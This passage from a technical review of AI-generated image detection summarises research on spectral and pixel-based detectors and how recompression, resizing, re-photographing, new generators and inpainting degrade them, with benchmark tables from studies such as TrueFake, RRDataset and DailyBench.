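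Early researchers had little reason to test their detectors against this change of generator. Mahara and Rishe (2025), in *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images*, reviewed nine pixel-based detectors and found that only three had been shown to work on a different family of generator from the one they were trained on. Frank and colleagues had expected their method to stay usable because it relied on a step that all GANs share, enlarging a small grid into a large picture. Diffusion models also use this step, but their spectra do not show the same grid patterns as GAN spectra.

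Hu, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared average DCT spectra in *S2F-Net* and found that images from diffusion models lacked the clusters of strong high-frequency components that GAN images had. They attribute this to better upsampling and noise modelling. The difference makes detectors that look for a fixed pattern less reliable, but this does not mean that diffusion images have the same spectra as photographs.

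### Spectral detectors in 2026

S2F-Net still uses the frequency domain but learns which parts of it matter:

1. It cuts random patches from the picture and ranks them by how much neighbouring pixels differ. It assembles the most textured patches into one new image and the smoothest into another, which destroys the scene.
2. It applies 30 fixed high-pass filters to each colour channel and condenses the results with a small CNN.
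3. It computes a Fourier transform of the condensed features and multiplies it by masks learned separately for the textured and the smooth image. The energy that remains in each band determines how much weight the corresponding features get.

The split reflects two weaknesses: generators reproduce complicated texture poorly, and they make plain areas too smooth. Accuracy averaged 90.5% over 17 generators. The transform applies to filtered features of a rearranged picture, so a dot in this spectrum cannot be simply interpreted in terms of the original image, unlike the blobs that Zhang and colleagues found.

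*An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection* (Kirui, Hyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for manipulated faces that uses two CNNs. A small one processes the logarithm of the Fourier strengths, and the other, Xception, processes the pixels. Cross-attention combines their outputs. The researchers tested the detector on two collections of manipulated face videos.

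| Network | Celeb-DF | FaceForensics++ |
|---|---|---|
| Xception alone | 99.42% | not given |
| Xception with a DCT branch | 99.31% | 94.46% |
| Xception with a Fourier branch | 99.61% | 95.48% |

On Celeb-DF, the Fourier branch added 0.19 points, and the DCT branch made the result slightly worse. The 101,491 face images came from 6,229 videos, about 16 per video. Unless the researchers kept each video on one side of the split, near-identical frames appear in both training and test data. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room to measure what a frequency branch contributes.

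Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *RA-Det* that detectors that rely on structural traces work only as long as generators leave them, and that recent generators increasingly suppress them. Their detector disturbs a picture slightly and measures how much a general-purpose vision model's representation of it changes. The representation changes more for generated images than for photographs. RA-Det still has one branch that uses the fine residual left after smoothing the picture.

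### Are the traces inherent?

By 2020, several groups had concluded that CNN-based generators cannot reproduce the high-frequency detail of photographs. Zhang et al. and Durall et al. attributed this failure to upsampling, while other researchers, according to *Model Synthesis for Zero-Shot Model Attribution* (2023), attributed it to the filters. A small filter has few weights, so it can't change its response to one frequency without also changing its response to nearby ones, which makes high-frequency detail hard to learn.

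Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, objected that the discrepancy is not inherent. They reasoned that a 64×64 grid cannot represent the highest frequencies of a 128×128 image, so an excess of those frequencies should arise in the last upsampling step, and changing that step alone should remove it.

Researchers took three GANs that used transposed convolution and changed only the last upsampling step, keeping the training method the same. The new versions filled in the added pixels with zeros, copies of neighboring pixels or averages of them, then applied filters of various sizes. All the versions that used zeros produced excess high-frequency energy. Of the 24 that used copies or averages, 22 avoided it, with comparable image quality.

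They then tested a detector that Dzanic and colleagues published in 2020. It describes the highest quarter of an image's frequencies with three numbers and compares them with labelled examples. The detector was trained on images from the original GANs, and the table shows the share of images from the altered GANs that it caught. In each case, one layer of 5×5 filters followed the last upsampling step.

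| Last enlargement | DCGAN | LSGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 84.8% | 88.2% | 99.8% |
| Copies | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Averages | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A change to one layer made almost every image pass as real. With StarGAN, however, averaging worked but copying left the excess in place, and the detector still correctly classified 52% of those images. Chandrasegaran and colleagues do not claim that their change always works, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that the excess is unavoidable. They also noticed that the published code for the penalty method of Durall and colleagues combines the penalty with copying in the last step, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement in the curves.

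The objection holds for the excess of fine waves, but earlier results had already shown its limits. Frank and colleagues had trained three versions of StyleGAN on bedrooms, one that upsampled by copying alone and two that added progressively stronger smoothing. The linear classifier's accuracy on their spectra fell from 98.2% with copying alone to 86.0% and 84.2% with smoothing, but a CNN still reached 100% on all three. The weights of a classifier trained on the most heavily smoothed version still formed a grid, so it was using upsampling traces that had become hard to see in the average spectrum.

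Both findings can be true because a curve of power per ring discards most of the spectrum. In a picture 128 pixels wide, the quarter-point blobs lie on a ring of about 200 values. If four of those have ten times the power of the rest, the ring's average rises by only 18%. The four values appear as bright dots in the full spectrum given to a CNN, but only as a small bump in the curve. Changing the last enlargement also leaves the earlier ones unchanged, and those can produce blobs of their own.

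Tan and colleagues accept that frequency patterns differ too much between GANs to support a general detector, so they rely on differences between nearby pixels instead. Their training images came from ProGAN, which upsamples by copying neighbouring pixels, but the detector also worked on generators that upsample by averaging them. This suggests that some relationship between neighbouring pixels persists when the upsampling method changes.

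A generator might not leave a trace. Wang and colleagues pointed out that no GAN had been trained until the network that judges its images could no longer detect them, and that synthetic images could become indistinguishable from real ones if that changed. People who make fake-news images mostly use existing generators, so traces are more likely to disappear because those generators improve than because someone deliberately evades detection. The absence of an upsampling trace therefore does not show that a picture is a photograph.

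## What recompression and re-photographing do to detectors

Editing and image generation leave most of their traces in a picture's finest detail, and platforms discard much of that detail on upload. For *TrueFake*, a 2025 dataset, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato uploaded 60,000 pictures to Facebook, X and Telegram, downloaded them and measured what had changed.

### What platforms do to an upload

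| Platform | JPEG quality | Resizing | Mean squared change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 61 to 92 | Widths above 720 pixels reduced to 720 | 17.6 |
| X | 87 | Widths above 1,200 pixels reduced to 1,200 | 9.3 |
| Telegram | 85 | Heights above 800 pixels reduced to 800 | 15.5 |

X did not alter pictures of up to 768×768 pixels. Facebook changed the pixels most, and it chose the compression quality separately for each picture. Its mean squared change of 17.6 amounts to roughly four brightness levels per pixel. Few viewers would notice a change of that size, but it is larger than the change from an edit that may have altered the pixels by only two or three levels.

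Platforms often revise their processing, so these settings may already be out of date.

### How the traces disappear

Suppose a generator leaves faint stripes in a plain grey area, with pixel columns alternating between 201 and 199. In an 8×8 block, the stripes produce four DCT coefficients besides the block average. The table gives the standard quantisation steps at quality 96 (light compression) and at quality 85, which Telegram uses.

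| Coefficient | Exact value | Step at 96 | Stored at 96 | Step at 85 | Stored at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(1, 0) | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C(3, 0) | 1.7 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| C(5, 0) | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| C(7, 0) | 7.2 | 5 | 1 | 18 | 0 |

At quality 96, the decoded columns still alternate between 201 and 199. At quality 85, all four coefficients round to zero and every pixel decodes to 200. The detector by Tan and colleagues, which uses differences between neighbouring pixels, would compute a difference of −2 in each 2×2 cell before the upload and 0 afterwards. A detector that uses the spectrum would lose the peak at the finest wave. In textured areas, other detail can push a coefficient over the rounding threshold, so part of a trace may survive.

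Resizing does a different kind of damage by changing the spacing of repeating patterns. Facebook shrinks a picture 1,024 pixels wide to 720, so a pattern that repeated every four pixels now repeats every 2.8, and its peak moves to another place in the spectrum. A pattern that repeated every two pixels would have to repeat every 1.4, which is too fine for a pixel grid to represent, so it either vanishes or turns into a false, coarser pattern.

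Shrinking an edited photograph and recompressing it removes evidence of the edit. At 70% scale, the old 8×8 JPEG blocks become 5.6 pixels wide and no longer line up with the new ones, which disturbs the double-compression pattern that would reveal a pasted region. Shrinking also averages neighbouring pixels, so a grainy background and a smooth pasted figure become more alike.

### Six detectors before and after sharing

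TrueFake contains 600,000 images. They are 100,000 photographs, 120,000 faces from three versions of StyleGAN, 200,000 pictures from five diffusion models, and the 180,000 copies that came back from the three platforms. The *TrueFake* team tested six detectors:

- NPR, the neighbouring-pixel detector by Tan and colleagues
- MISLNet, the small CNN that Bayar and Stamm built around a constrained filter layer
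- R50-ND, a ResNet50 that skips the usual shrinking step in its first layer, trained on pictures with random compression, blur and noise
- R50-E2P, the team's own design, which keeps a ResNet50 as trained on ImageNet and trains only a small layer on top
- CLIP-D, which trains a single layer on top of CLIP's image features, using compressed pictures in training
- P2G, which also uses CLIP but had no compressed pictures in training

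The team trained every detector on unshared photographs and unshared images from StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion XL. Each detector correctly classified at least 93% of unshared test images from these sources. The next table gives the true positive rates for StyleGAN2 faces. Because the detectors were trained on StyleGAN2 images, the drops in these rates come from sharing alone.

| Detector | Unshared | Facebook | Telegram | X |
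|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| P2G | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| R50-E2P | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| MISLNet | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| CLIP-D | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| R50-ND | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

NPR detected every face before upload to Facebook and none afterward. The results on X help to separate the effects of compression and resizing. StyleGAN2 faces are 1,024 pixels wide, too narrow for X to resize, so compression at quality 87 was enough to reduce NPR's detection rate to 0.04. X did not alter the smaller images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and NPR's detection rates on them stayed at about 0.4.

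Averages over all eight generators and both collections of photographs, worked out from the published figures, show what happened to genuine pictures as well.

| Detector | Synthetic images caught, unshared | Photographs passed, unshared | Synthetic images caught, Facebook | Photographs passed, Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| P2G | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
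| R50-E2P | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| MISLNet | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| CLIP-D | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| R50-ND | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

R50-ND's average on synthetic images did not fall after sharing, partly because it did better on shared StyleGAN3 faces. It missed every unshared one but caught 46% of those shared on Facebook. Without StyleGAN3, its average fell from 0.90 to 0.86. CLIP-D was the best detector overall, but it flagged 21% of the genuine portraits shared on Facebook.

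### News scenes, repeated sharing and re-photographing

People often share a picture several times, and sometimes they photograph a newspaper page or a television screen. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RRDataset, which covers both cases. It has 10,000 photographs and 10,000 generated images. In each group, 6,000 show subjects typical of news, such as war, disasters, politics and public health. The news photographs come from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and the UN.

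Li and colleagues put every picture through two to six rounds of sharing on services including WhatsApp, WeChat, Telegram, Facebook and X. About two thirds went through at least four rounds. They also re-digitised every picture, using four methods equally often: scanning a colour print, photographing a print, photographing a screen and photographing a projection. A re-digitised copy of a generated image still counts as generated.

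All but one of the 17 detectors tested were trained on images made by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then further trained on part of RRDataset. The table lists some of these detectors with the percentage of images each classified correctly.

| Detector | Generated: original | Generated: shared | Generated: re-digitised | Real: original | Real: shared | Real: re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
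| DRCT | 93.5 | 92.8 | 64.3 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| DIRE | 89.7 | 90.3 | 1.4 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| AIDE | 79.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 78.9 | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| ResNet50 of Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 72.4 | 65.7 | 43.1 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| DCT detector of Frank and colleagues | 79.6 | 58.1 | 46.3 | 75.9 | 82.1 | 70.0 |
| NPR | 49.2 | 28.1 | 38.7 | 96.2 | 97.1 | 92.4 |
| Freq-Net | 76.1 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 82.2 | 98.6 | 78.0 |
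| SAFE | 98.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 88.2 | 98.9 | 98.8 |

DRCT, which trains on pictures redrawn by a diffusion model, had the best overall accuracy at 89.6%. The two frequency-based detectors in the table, Freq-Net and the one by Frank and colleagues, lost more accuracy after images were shared than the ResNet50 trained on pixels. But Fusing, which also uses pixels and combines features of the whole picture with features of small patches, fell from 87% to 7% on generated images.

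The Stable Diffusion 1.4 images came from GenImage, whose format bias can lead a network to treat compression as a sign that an image is real. This may have increased some of these losses.

Re-digitisation was harder still, and 16 of the 17 detectors caught fewer generated images after it. DIRE, which sharing hardly affected, fell from 90% to 1%. It measures how well a diffusion model reproduces a picture. A photograph of a screen has its own lens blur and sensor noise, so the model probably reproduces it as poorly as any other photograph. AIDE, which combines CLIP features with features of fine detail, lost only three points. Li and colleagues think CLIP helped because the content of a scene survives re-photographing.

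### People and vision-language models

Li and colleagues also tested ten vision-language models, which take images as input and answer in text, without special training for the task. On original files, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 94.5% accurate, within half a point of the best detector. Its accuracy fell to 84.7% on shared images and 73.1% on re-digitised ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 89.9%, 83.7% and 73.9% on the same three sets. When the prompt described the effects of sharing and re-digitisation and asked GPT-4o to concentrate on the content, its average across the three sets rose from 84.1% to 87.5%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

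The same study had 192 participants, who judged either everyday scenes or news scenes without a time limit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the first round.

| Pictures | Original | Shared | Re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, generated | 65 | 47 | 42 |
| Everyday scenes, real | 82 | 72 | 84 |
| News scenes, generated | 46 | 23 | 29 |
| News scenes, real | 84 | 79 | 65 |

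People missed more than three quarters of the generated news scenes after the images had been shared. After studying a few examples, they caught 42% of such scenes in a second test. Overall accuracy rose from 54.5% to 64.5% on news scenes and from 65.1% to 73.3% on everyday scenes. Every participant took both tests, so practice may explain part of the gain.

In the group that judged news scenes, 89% said they assume an image is AI-generated when they cannot decide. But in the first round they labelled only about 22% of the shared news pictures as AI-generated, although half of those pictures were. They may have felt less doubt than they should have. The suspicion they reported could still do harm outside a test, because it also applies to genuine news photographs.

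### Two ways to fail

Detectors usually become more likely to label a picture "real" when it is damaged. In RRDataset, 14 of the 17 detectors caught fewer generated images after sharing, and 11 of those 14 also correctly labelled more genuine photographs as real. Freq-Net's accuracy on photographs rose from 82% to 99%, even though it no longer worked as a detector. SAFE's accuracy on shared pictures averaged 49.9%, about the same as the 50% it would get by labelling every picture real.

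MISLNet failed in the opposite direction. In TrueFake, it classified 99% of the unshared portraits as real, but only 41% after Facebook had processed them. For the other photographs, the rate fell from 97% to 43%. Its true positive rate on StyleGAN3 faces rose from 0.00 to 0.78 after the same processing, but the network was then flagging most pictures, real or synthetic, so this was not an improvement. Among 1,000 Facebook pictures, 100 of them synthetic, it would flag about 76 synthetic images and 522 photographs, a precision of 13%.

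*TrueFake* attributes MISLNet's false alarms to a shift in the features the detector uses. Resizing and compression change the prediction errors that its first layer computes, in real photographs as well as fake images. Re-digitisation also caused false alarms in RRDataset, where Fusing's accuracy on real photographs fell from 92% to 74% and GPT-4o's from 93% to 77%.

An operator therefore can't always correct for platform damage by lowering the threshold. Lowering it might help with NPR, if the damage hasn't changed how NPR ranks pictures, but it would make MISLNet worse.

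### Training with simulated damage

The obvious remedy is to compress and resize both the real and the fake training pictures, so that the network cannot rely on traces that compression destroys. P2G and CLIP-D both use CLIP features, but only CLIP-D was trained on compressed pictures. On Facebook, P2G caught 54% of the synthetic images and CLIP-D caught 88%. The two also differ in other ways, so training on compressed pictures explains only part of the gap.

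Training on degraded images does not always make a detector robust. The *TrueFake* team trained MISLNet with random compression, blur, resizing and cropping, but it still failed on genuine photographs. The team notes that MISLNet started from random weights, while R50-ND and CLIP-D started from networks pretrained on large collections of real pictures. R50-E2P had both pretraining and training on degraded images, yet it still missed half of the StyleGAN2 faces on Telegram and X. Its ResNet50 was frozen, so training on degraded images could adjust only the small layer on top.

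Developers can also train on pictures that have been shared on a platform. An earlier study of shared face images, which TrueFake cites, found that this preserved accuracy. But a network may lose accuracy on undamaged files as it trains on shared ones, and developers would have to repeat the training whenever a platform changed its settings.

The largest recent test of simulated damage is the competition described in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset contains 108,750 real images and 185,750 images from 42 generators. The organisers matched the generated images to the real ones in size and JPEG quality, then distorted half of the test images with one to five successive operations, drawn from 36 types such as compression, blur and noise. The table gives the AUC of six of the nine best-placed teams.

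| Team | Undistorted images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| MICV | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| Ant International | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| vincentlc | 0.953 | 0.873 |
| Reagvis Labs | 0.945 | 0.860 |
| Shallow Real | 0.995 | 0.834 |

Shallow Real was almost as good as the winners on undistorted images but the worst of the nine on distorted ones. The two leading teams adapted very large general-purpose vision models and trained them on about a million pictures or more, with several levels of distortion. This approach takes a lot of computing power. Ant International's system has 14 billion parameters and processes about two pictures per second on a high-end graphics processor.

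Small forensic CNNs played a minor role. Reagvis Labs combined six networks, including a CNN with fixed and constrained high-pass filters that contributed about 9% of the final weighted score. That CNN takes about 5 milliseconds per image.

An AUC of 0.97 does not measure the accuracy an operator would get. The distortions were also simulated, and teams could prepare for them. TeleAI-TeleGuard, for example, added three types of distortion to its training after inspecting the validation images.

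### Do reconstruction-based detectors hold up?

DIRE and DRCT did well on shared pictures in RRDataset, but other tests of the same designs gave much less favourable results. Kang et al. (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images*, tested nine detectors on GenImage. At JPEG quality 90, DIRE's accuracy was 52.8% and its AUC was 0.71. At quality 70 they were 50.3% and 0.59, and with an AUC that low, no threshold would have made it accurate. Between quality 90 and quality 70, DRCT's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 76.2%, and that of the paper's own reconstruction-based detector fell from 85.6% to 79.1%.

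The extra training on RRDataset probably explains part of the difference, since it used the same kind of pictures as the test. AIDE's results also suggest this, because it was among the steadiest detectors in RRDataset but had an accuracy of 57.2% at quality 90 in the test by Kang et al.

Resizing images before detection also affects performance. The AUC of the autoencoder-based detector that Zhou and Wang audited fell by about 0.05 at quality 50 when they first resized the images to 512 pixels, and by about 0.09, from 0.785 to 0.694, at the original size. Resizing raised the AUC for BigGAN from 0.53 to 0.91 but lowered it for Midjourney from 0.99 to 0.83.

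### Robustness tests from 2026

Several of the newest detectors lose little under JPEG compression in their developers' tests. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares a new detector, CuRe, with four others on images from 20 sources. The figures are percentages for balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. No detector received extra training for the test.

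| Detector | Quality 100 | Quality 90 | Quality 70 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 70.6 | 64.8 |
| DRCT | 73.4 | 72.0 | 71.1 | 67.7 | 64.7 |
| DDA | 85.0 | 82.0 | 77.2 | 74.2 | 70.5 |
| GAPL | 91.3 | 89.1 | 85.8 | 81.9 | 74.7 |
| CuRe | 92.8 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 91.7 | 90.4 |

CuRe also kept 92.2% when the pictures were reduced to half size. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for a detector that takes pixels as input and uses frequency data only as an additional training signal. Its balanced accuracy fell from 98.6% at quality 100 to 96.2% at quality 60. Frequency data may be more useful for guiding training than as the input to a finished detector. In both papers the steadiest detector is the developers' own, so independent tests on pictures from real platforms would be more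 convincing.

In *Look Closer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 64×64-pixel crops, each with its own label. Its accuracy fell from 93.4% on clean images to 86.8% at half size and 80.7% after JPEG compression. They no longer have a record of the JPEG quality factor, so the severity of the compression is unknown.

Haque, Murshed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR*, tried to make detectors less dependent on texture by adding information about a picture's layout during training. For one detector, PatchCraft, this raised accuracy by 18.6 points at quality 95, but at quality 50 the modified version did worse than the original. They attribute this to the false edges that strong compression creates at the borders of the 8×8 blocks, since a network trained to use layout may respond to these edges as if they were structure.

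The choice of test can hide a detector's weaknesses. *S2F-Net* uses only quality 95 to represent compression on social platforms, although the highest quality the TrueFake team measured on its three platforms was 92. *TextRich* (2026) tests detectors on text-heavy images, such as posters and screenshots, made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. NPR was the best detector on the original files and hardly suffered from blur, but it was not robust to JPEG compression, so a test with blur alone would have made it look reliable.

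Most tests apply one kind of damage at a time. In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, identifying which model generated a picture. Their method compares how a model's autoencoder changes the picture at each frequency when applied twice. The best version had an average AUC of 0.97 on pictures shared through Telegram, WeChat and Facebook. In a separate test with simulated damage, its AUC fell from 0.98 after one operation to 0.86 after two and 0.64 after three. The pictures in RRDataset went through four rounds of sharing on average, and each round can both resize and compress a picture.

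## Detection of images from new generators

A detector can also fail on a clean, unshared file if a newer generator made the image. In TrueFake, two CNNs trained on StyleGAN2 images failed on StyleGAN3 faces.

### Why the next generator's images pass as real

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, traced detectors' failure on images from new generators to what the networks learn in training. A network trained on GAN images learns patterns that mark an image as fake, but it doesn't have to learn anything about photographs. "Real" becomes what they call a "sink" class, and the network assigns to it any image without those patterns, including images from generators it has never seen.

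Suppose a network measures two traces in each image. Trace A comes from the generator in the training set, and trace B comes only from a later generator. Each training step changes each trace's weight in proportion to the error times the strength of the trace. Trace B has strength 0 in every training image, so its weight stays at its starting value, here 0. Training might end with the score σ(3A + 0·B − 6), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

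| Image | Trace A | Trace B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Training generator | 4 | 0 | 0.998 |
| Later generator | 0 | 5 | 0.002 |

The later generator leaves the strongest trace in the table, but its image gets the same score as a photograph, so no threshold can separate the two. If it also left a weak version of trace A, with strength 1.5, its images would score 0.18, and a lower threshold would detect them.

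The traces that generators leave in images vary from one generator to another. *GenSyn10* (2026) cites evidence that detectors trained on GAN images fail on diffusion images, and vice versa.

### Published detectors on recent generators

In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 published detectors and one of their own on images from seven recent generators. They took photographs from a large web collection, had a vision-language model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to the generators. They removed small or unattractive pictures, so the test contains few obvious failures. Several detectors that reach 91% to 96% balanced accuracy on GenImage reached only 52% to 79% on this test.

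The table shows the percentage of images that eight of the detectors classified correctly, for all the photographs and for four of the generators. The last column shows the average for all seven generators.

| Detector | Type | Photographs | FLUX.2 | Qwen-Image | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Neighbouring pixels | 62 | 66.2 | 80.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 | 67.5 |
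| SAFE | Small CNN | 95 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 77.7 | 54.5 |
| AIDE | CLIP features and fine detail | 94 | 12.2 | 22.6 | 5.7 | 15.3 | 55.2 |
| UnivFD | CLIP features | 99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 49.8 |
| DRCT | Trained on redrawn pictures | 85 | 27.7 | 30.1 | 22.9 | 22.3 | 56.4 |
| B-Free | Trained on matched pairs | 90 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 52.7 |
| DDA | Trained on matched pairs | 86 | 22.7 | 56.5 | 45.3 | 51.1 | 67.7 |
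| DINO-Det | Features of a very large vision model | 94 | 51.5 | 58.9 | 29.4 | 54.4 | 76.5 |

Most rows show the sink pattern, in which the detector passes nearly all photographs but catches few generated images. NPR, the neighbouring-pixel detector by Tan and colleagues, fails differently because it also flags 38% of the photographs. If 100 of 1,000 pictures came from Nano Banana 2 and the rest were photographs, NPR would flag about 59 generated images and 340 photographs, a precision of 15%.

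Newer generators are not always harder to detect. SAFE caught 78% of the GPT-Image 2 pictures but almost none from the older FLUX.2. The samples from the two commercial generators, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2, are small (probably a few hundred images each), so differences of a few percentage points in those columns mean little.

*TextRich* tests GPT-Image 2 on images that contain text, as most images in fact checks do. It has 6,109 generated and 5,986 real images in six categories: commercial posters, academic posters, infographics, receipts, tables and app screenshots. The researchers used five published detectors without further training.

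| Detector | Input | Generated images caught | Real images passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 of Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Pixels | 12.2% | 99.0% | 55.1% |
| FreqNet | Fourier spectrum | 16.7% | 99.2% | 57.5% |
| SPAI | Spectrum | 14.1% | 96.0% | 54.6% |
| UnivFD | CLIP features | 7.9% | 93.6% | 50.3% |
| NPR | Neighbouring pixels | 81.2% | 96.8% | 89.0% |

NPR detected almost none of the generated tables. The ResNet50 detected 62% of them but did poorly on most other categories. After JPEG compression at quality 65, NPR's true positive rate dropped to nearly zero in all six categories. Qwen3.5-27B, a general vision-language model, was 74% accurate without special training but detected only 7% of the generated tables.

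### Why NPR's results disagree

NPR's results vary so much that its rank depends on the test. Its accuracy was 89.0% in TextRich, 67.5% in DailyBench, and only 51.8% in *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. In *AIGI-26*, it detected 5.4% of the generated images.

File format probably explains much of this. TextRich stores its generated images as PNGs and some of its real ones as JPEGs, whereas Ding and colleagues re-saved every image as a JPEG. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, tested the effect of format directly. They made four versions of each image: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP (another compressed format) and a version simulating three reposts. They compared each version of the real images with each version of the generated ones, in 16 pairings.

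NPR's mean AUC over the 16 pairings was 0.49. In the worst pairing it was 0.13, which means NPR usually ranked the real images as more suspicious than the generated ones. Swapping the versions of the real and generated images changed NPR's AUC by 0.36 on average, but changed the AUC of CuRe, a recent detector built on a large pretrained model, by less than 0.01. NPR's 89% in TextRich is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise GPT-Image 2 pictures on a platform that recompresses uploads.

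The rank of frequency detectors varies by generator. In *REALIS* (2026), FreqNet was weak on many generators but had the highest AUC of the compared detectors on Kandinsky 5. Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo use the same autoencoder but were not equally easy to detect, so the autoencoder can't be the only source of usable traces.

### Photographs with one altered detail

Inpainting means using a generator to replace part of a real photograph, such as a single object. Many inpainting tools convert the whole photograph into a small internal grid, change part of the grid and decode all of it. The decoder slightly alters every pixel, including those outside the edited region, mainly by losing fine noise. A detector of synthetic images may therefore flag the picture without recognising the new object.

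*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* tests this on 30,000 photographs, each in three versions: the original, a copy inpainted in the usual way, and a copy that keeps the same generated content but restores the original pixels everywhere else. The table gives accuracy on a balanced mix of original and edited pictures.

| Detector | Whole file decoded | Only the edited region generated |
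|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023, which relies on spectral traces | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% |
| Hive Moderation, commercial | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine, commercial | 92.6% | 55.5% |

Hive Moderation detected 83% of the edited pictures in the first condition and 10% in the second, although the new objects were the same in both. B-Free seems robust, but its accuracy was about 56% on the three quarters of test pictures where the edit covered at most a fifth of the image.

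A further test supports the explanation. Corvi2023 flagged 1% of untouched photographs, but 91% of those that had only been passed through the autoencoder. It flagged 11% of the pictures in which only the edited region was generated. The study attributes 97% of the change in the background's spectrum to the autoencoder.

These detectors can therefore miss an altered detail in a news photograph or flag a genuine photograph as fake. The median edit in the test covered about 4% of the picture, equivalent to a 200×200-pixel square in a 1,000×1,000-pixel photograph. If a network outputs 1 wherever it finds a trace and 0 elsewhere, then averages over the picture, such an edit gives 0.04 instead of 1. A detector that examines only a central crop of 256×256 pixels covers less than 7% of that photograph and may miss the edit entirely. A detector could also flag a genuine photograph that has been passed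 through software with a similar autoencoder, even though its content is unchanged.

People are not a reliable backup for automatic detectors. In a study with 153 participants, accuracy was 64% on pictures inpainted in the usual way and 56% on pictures in which only the edited region was generated.

*DailyBench* includes a separate set of edited photographs, in which six AI models removed or replaced an object or filled a random rectangle. NPR's balanced accuracy on this set was 54%, SAFE's 55% and DINO-Det's 58%. PROBE did best, at 71% overall, but its accuracy ranged from 92% on edits by Qwen-Image-Edit to about 62% on edits by FLUX-Fill. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also includes local edits, along with pictures that GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 rebuilt from a reference photograph. Existing detectors did worse on this benchmark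 than on older ones.

Training on locally edited pictures helps only partly. After training on ordinary inpainting, EfficientNet, a CNN, was 95% accurate on pictures of that kind but 57% accurate on pictures where only the edited region was generated. Training on an equal mix of the two kinds changed these figures to 89% and 69%, respectively. On pictures from an inpainting model that was not in the training data, the best mixture reached 59%. Ten times as much training data added only about 7.5 points.

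A network that marks edited pixels, such as TruFor, is better suited to doctored news photographs, provided its training data included similar edits. People can also remove traces deliberately, so a low score is least reliable when a picture's maker had a reason to hide its origin.

### Retraining on recent images

Retraining on recent images is the simplest response that researchers have tried. It changes only the data, so a detector can keep taking pixels, residuals or spectra as input. Ding and colleagues retrained each detector on 12,660 images from their benchmark, half of them real, and tested it on the other 240,540. The training set contained only about 240 images from each of the 26 generators. They then tested the same detectors on DailyBench. All test results are given as accuracy.

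| Detector | Input | As published | Retrained | Retrained, on DailyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 of Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Pixels | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% |
| NPR | Neighbouring pixels | 51.8% | 70.5% | 63.1% |
| FreqNet | Fourier spectrum | 55.4% | 67.2% | 49.7% |
| DFFreq | Wavelet and Fourier features | 50.1% | 66.1% | 60.4% |
| UnivFD | CLIP features | 52.9% | 78.5% | 52.9% |
| AIDE | CLIP features and fine detail | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% |
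| MAFDNet | Filtered pixels and Fourier statistics | not applicable | 88.5% | 69.8% |

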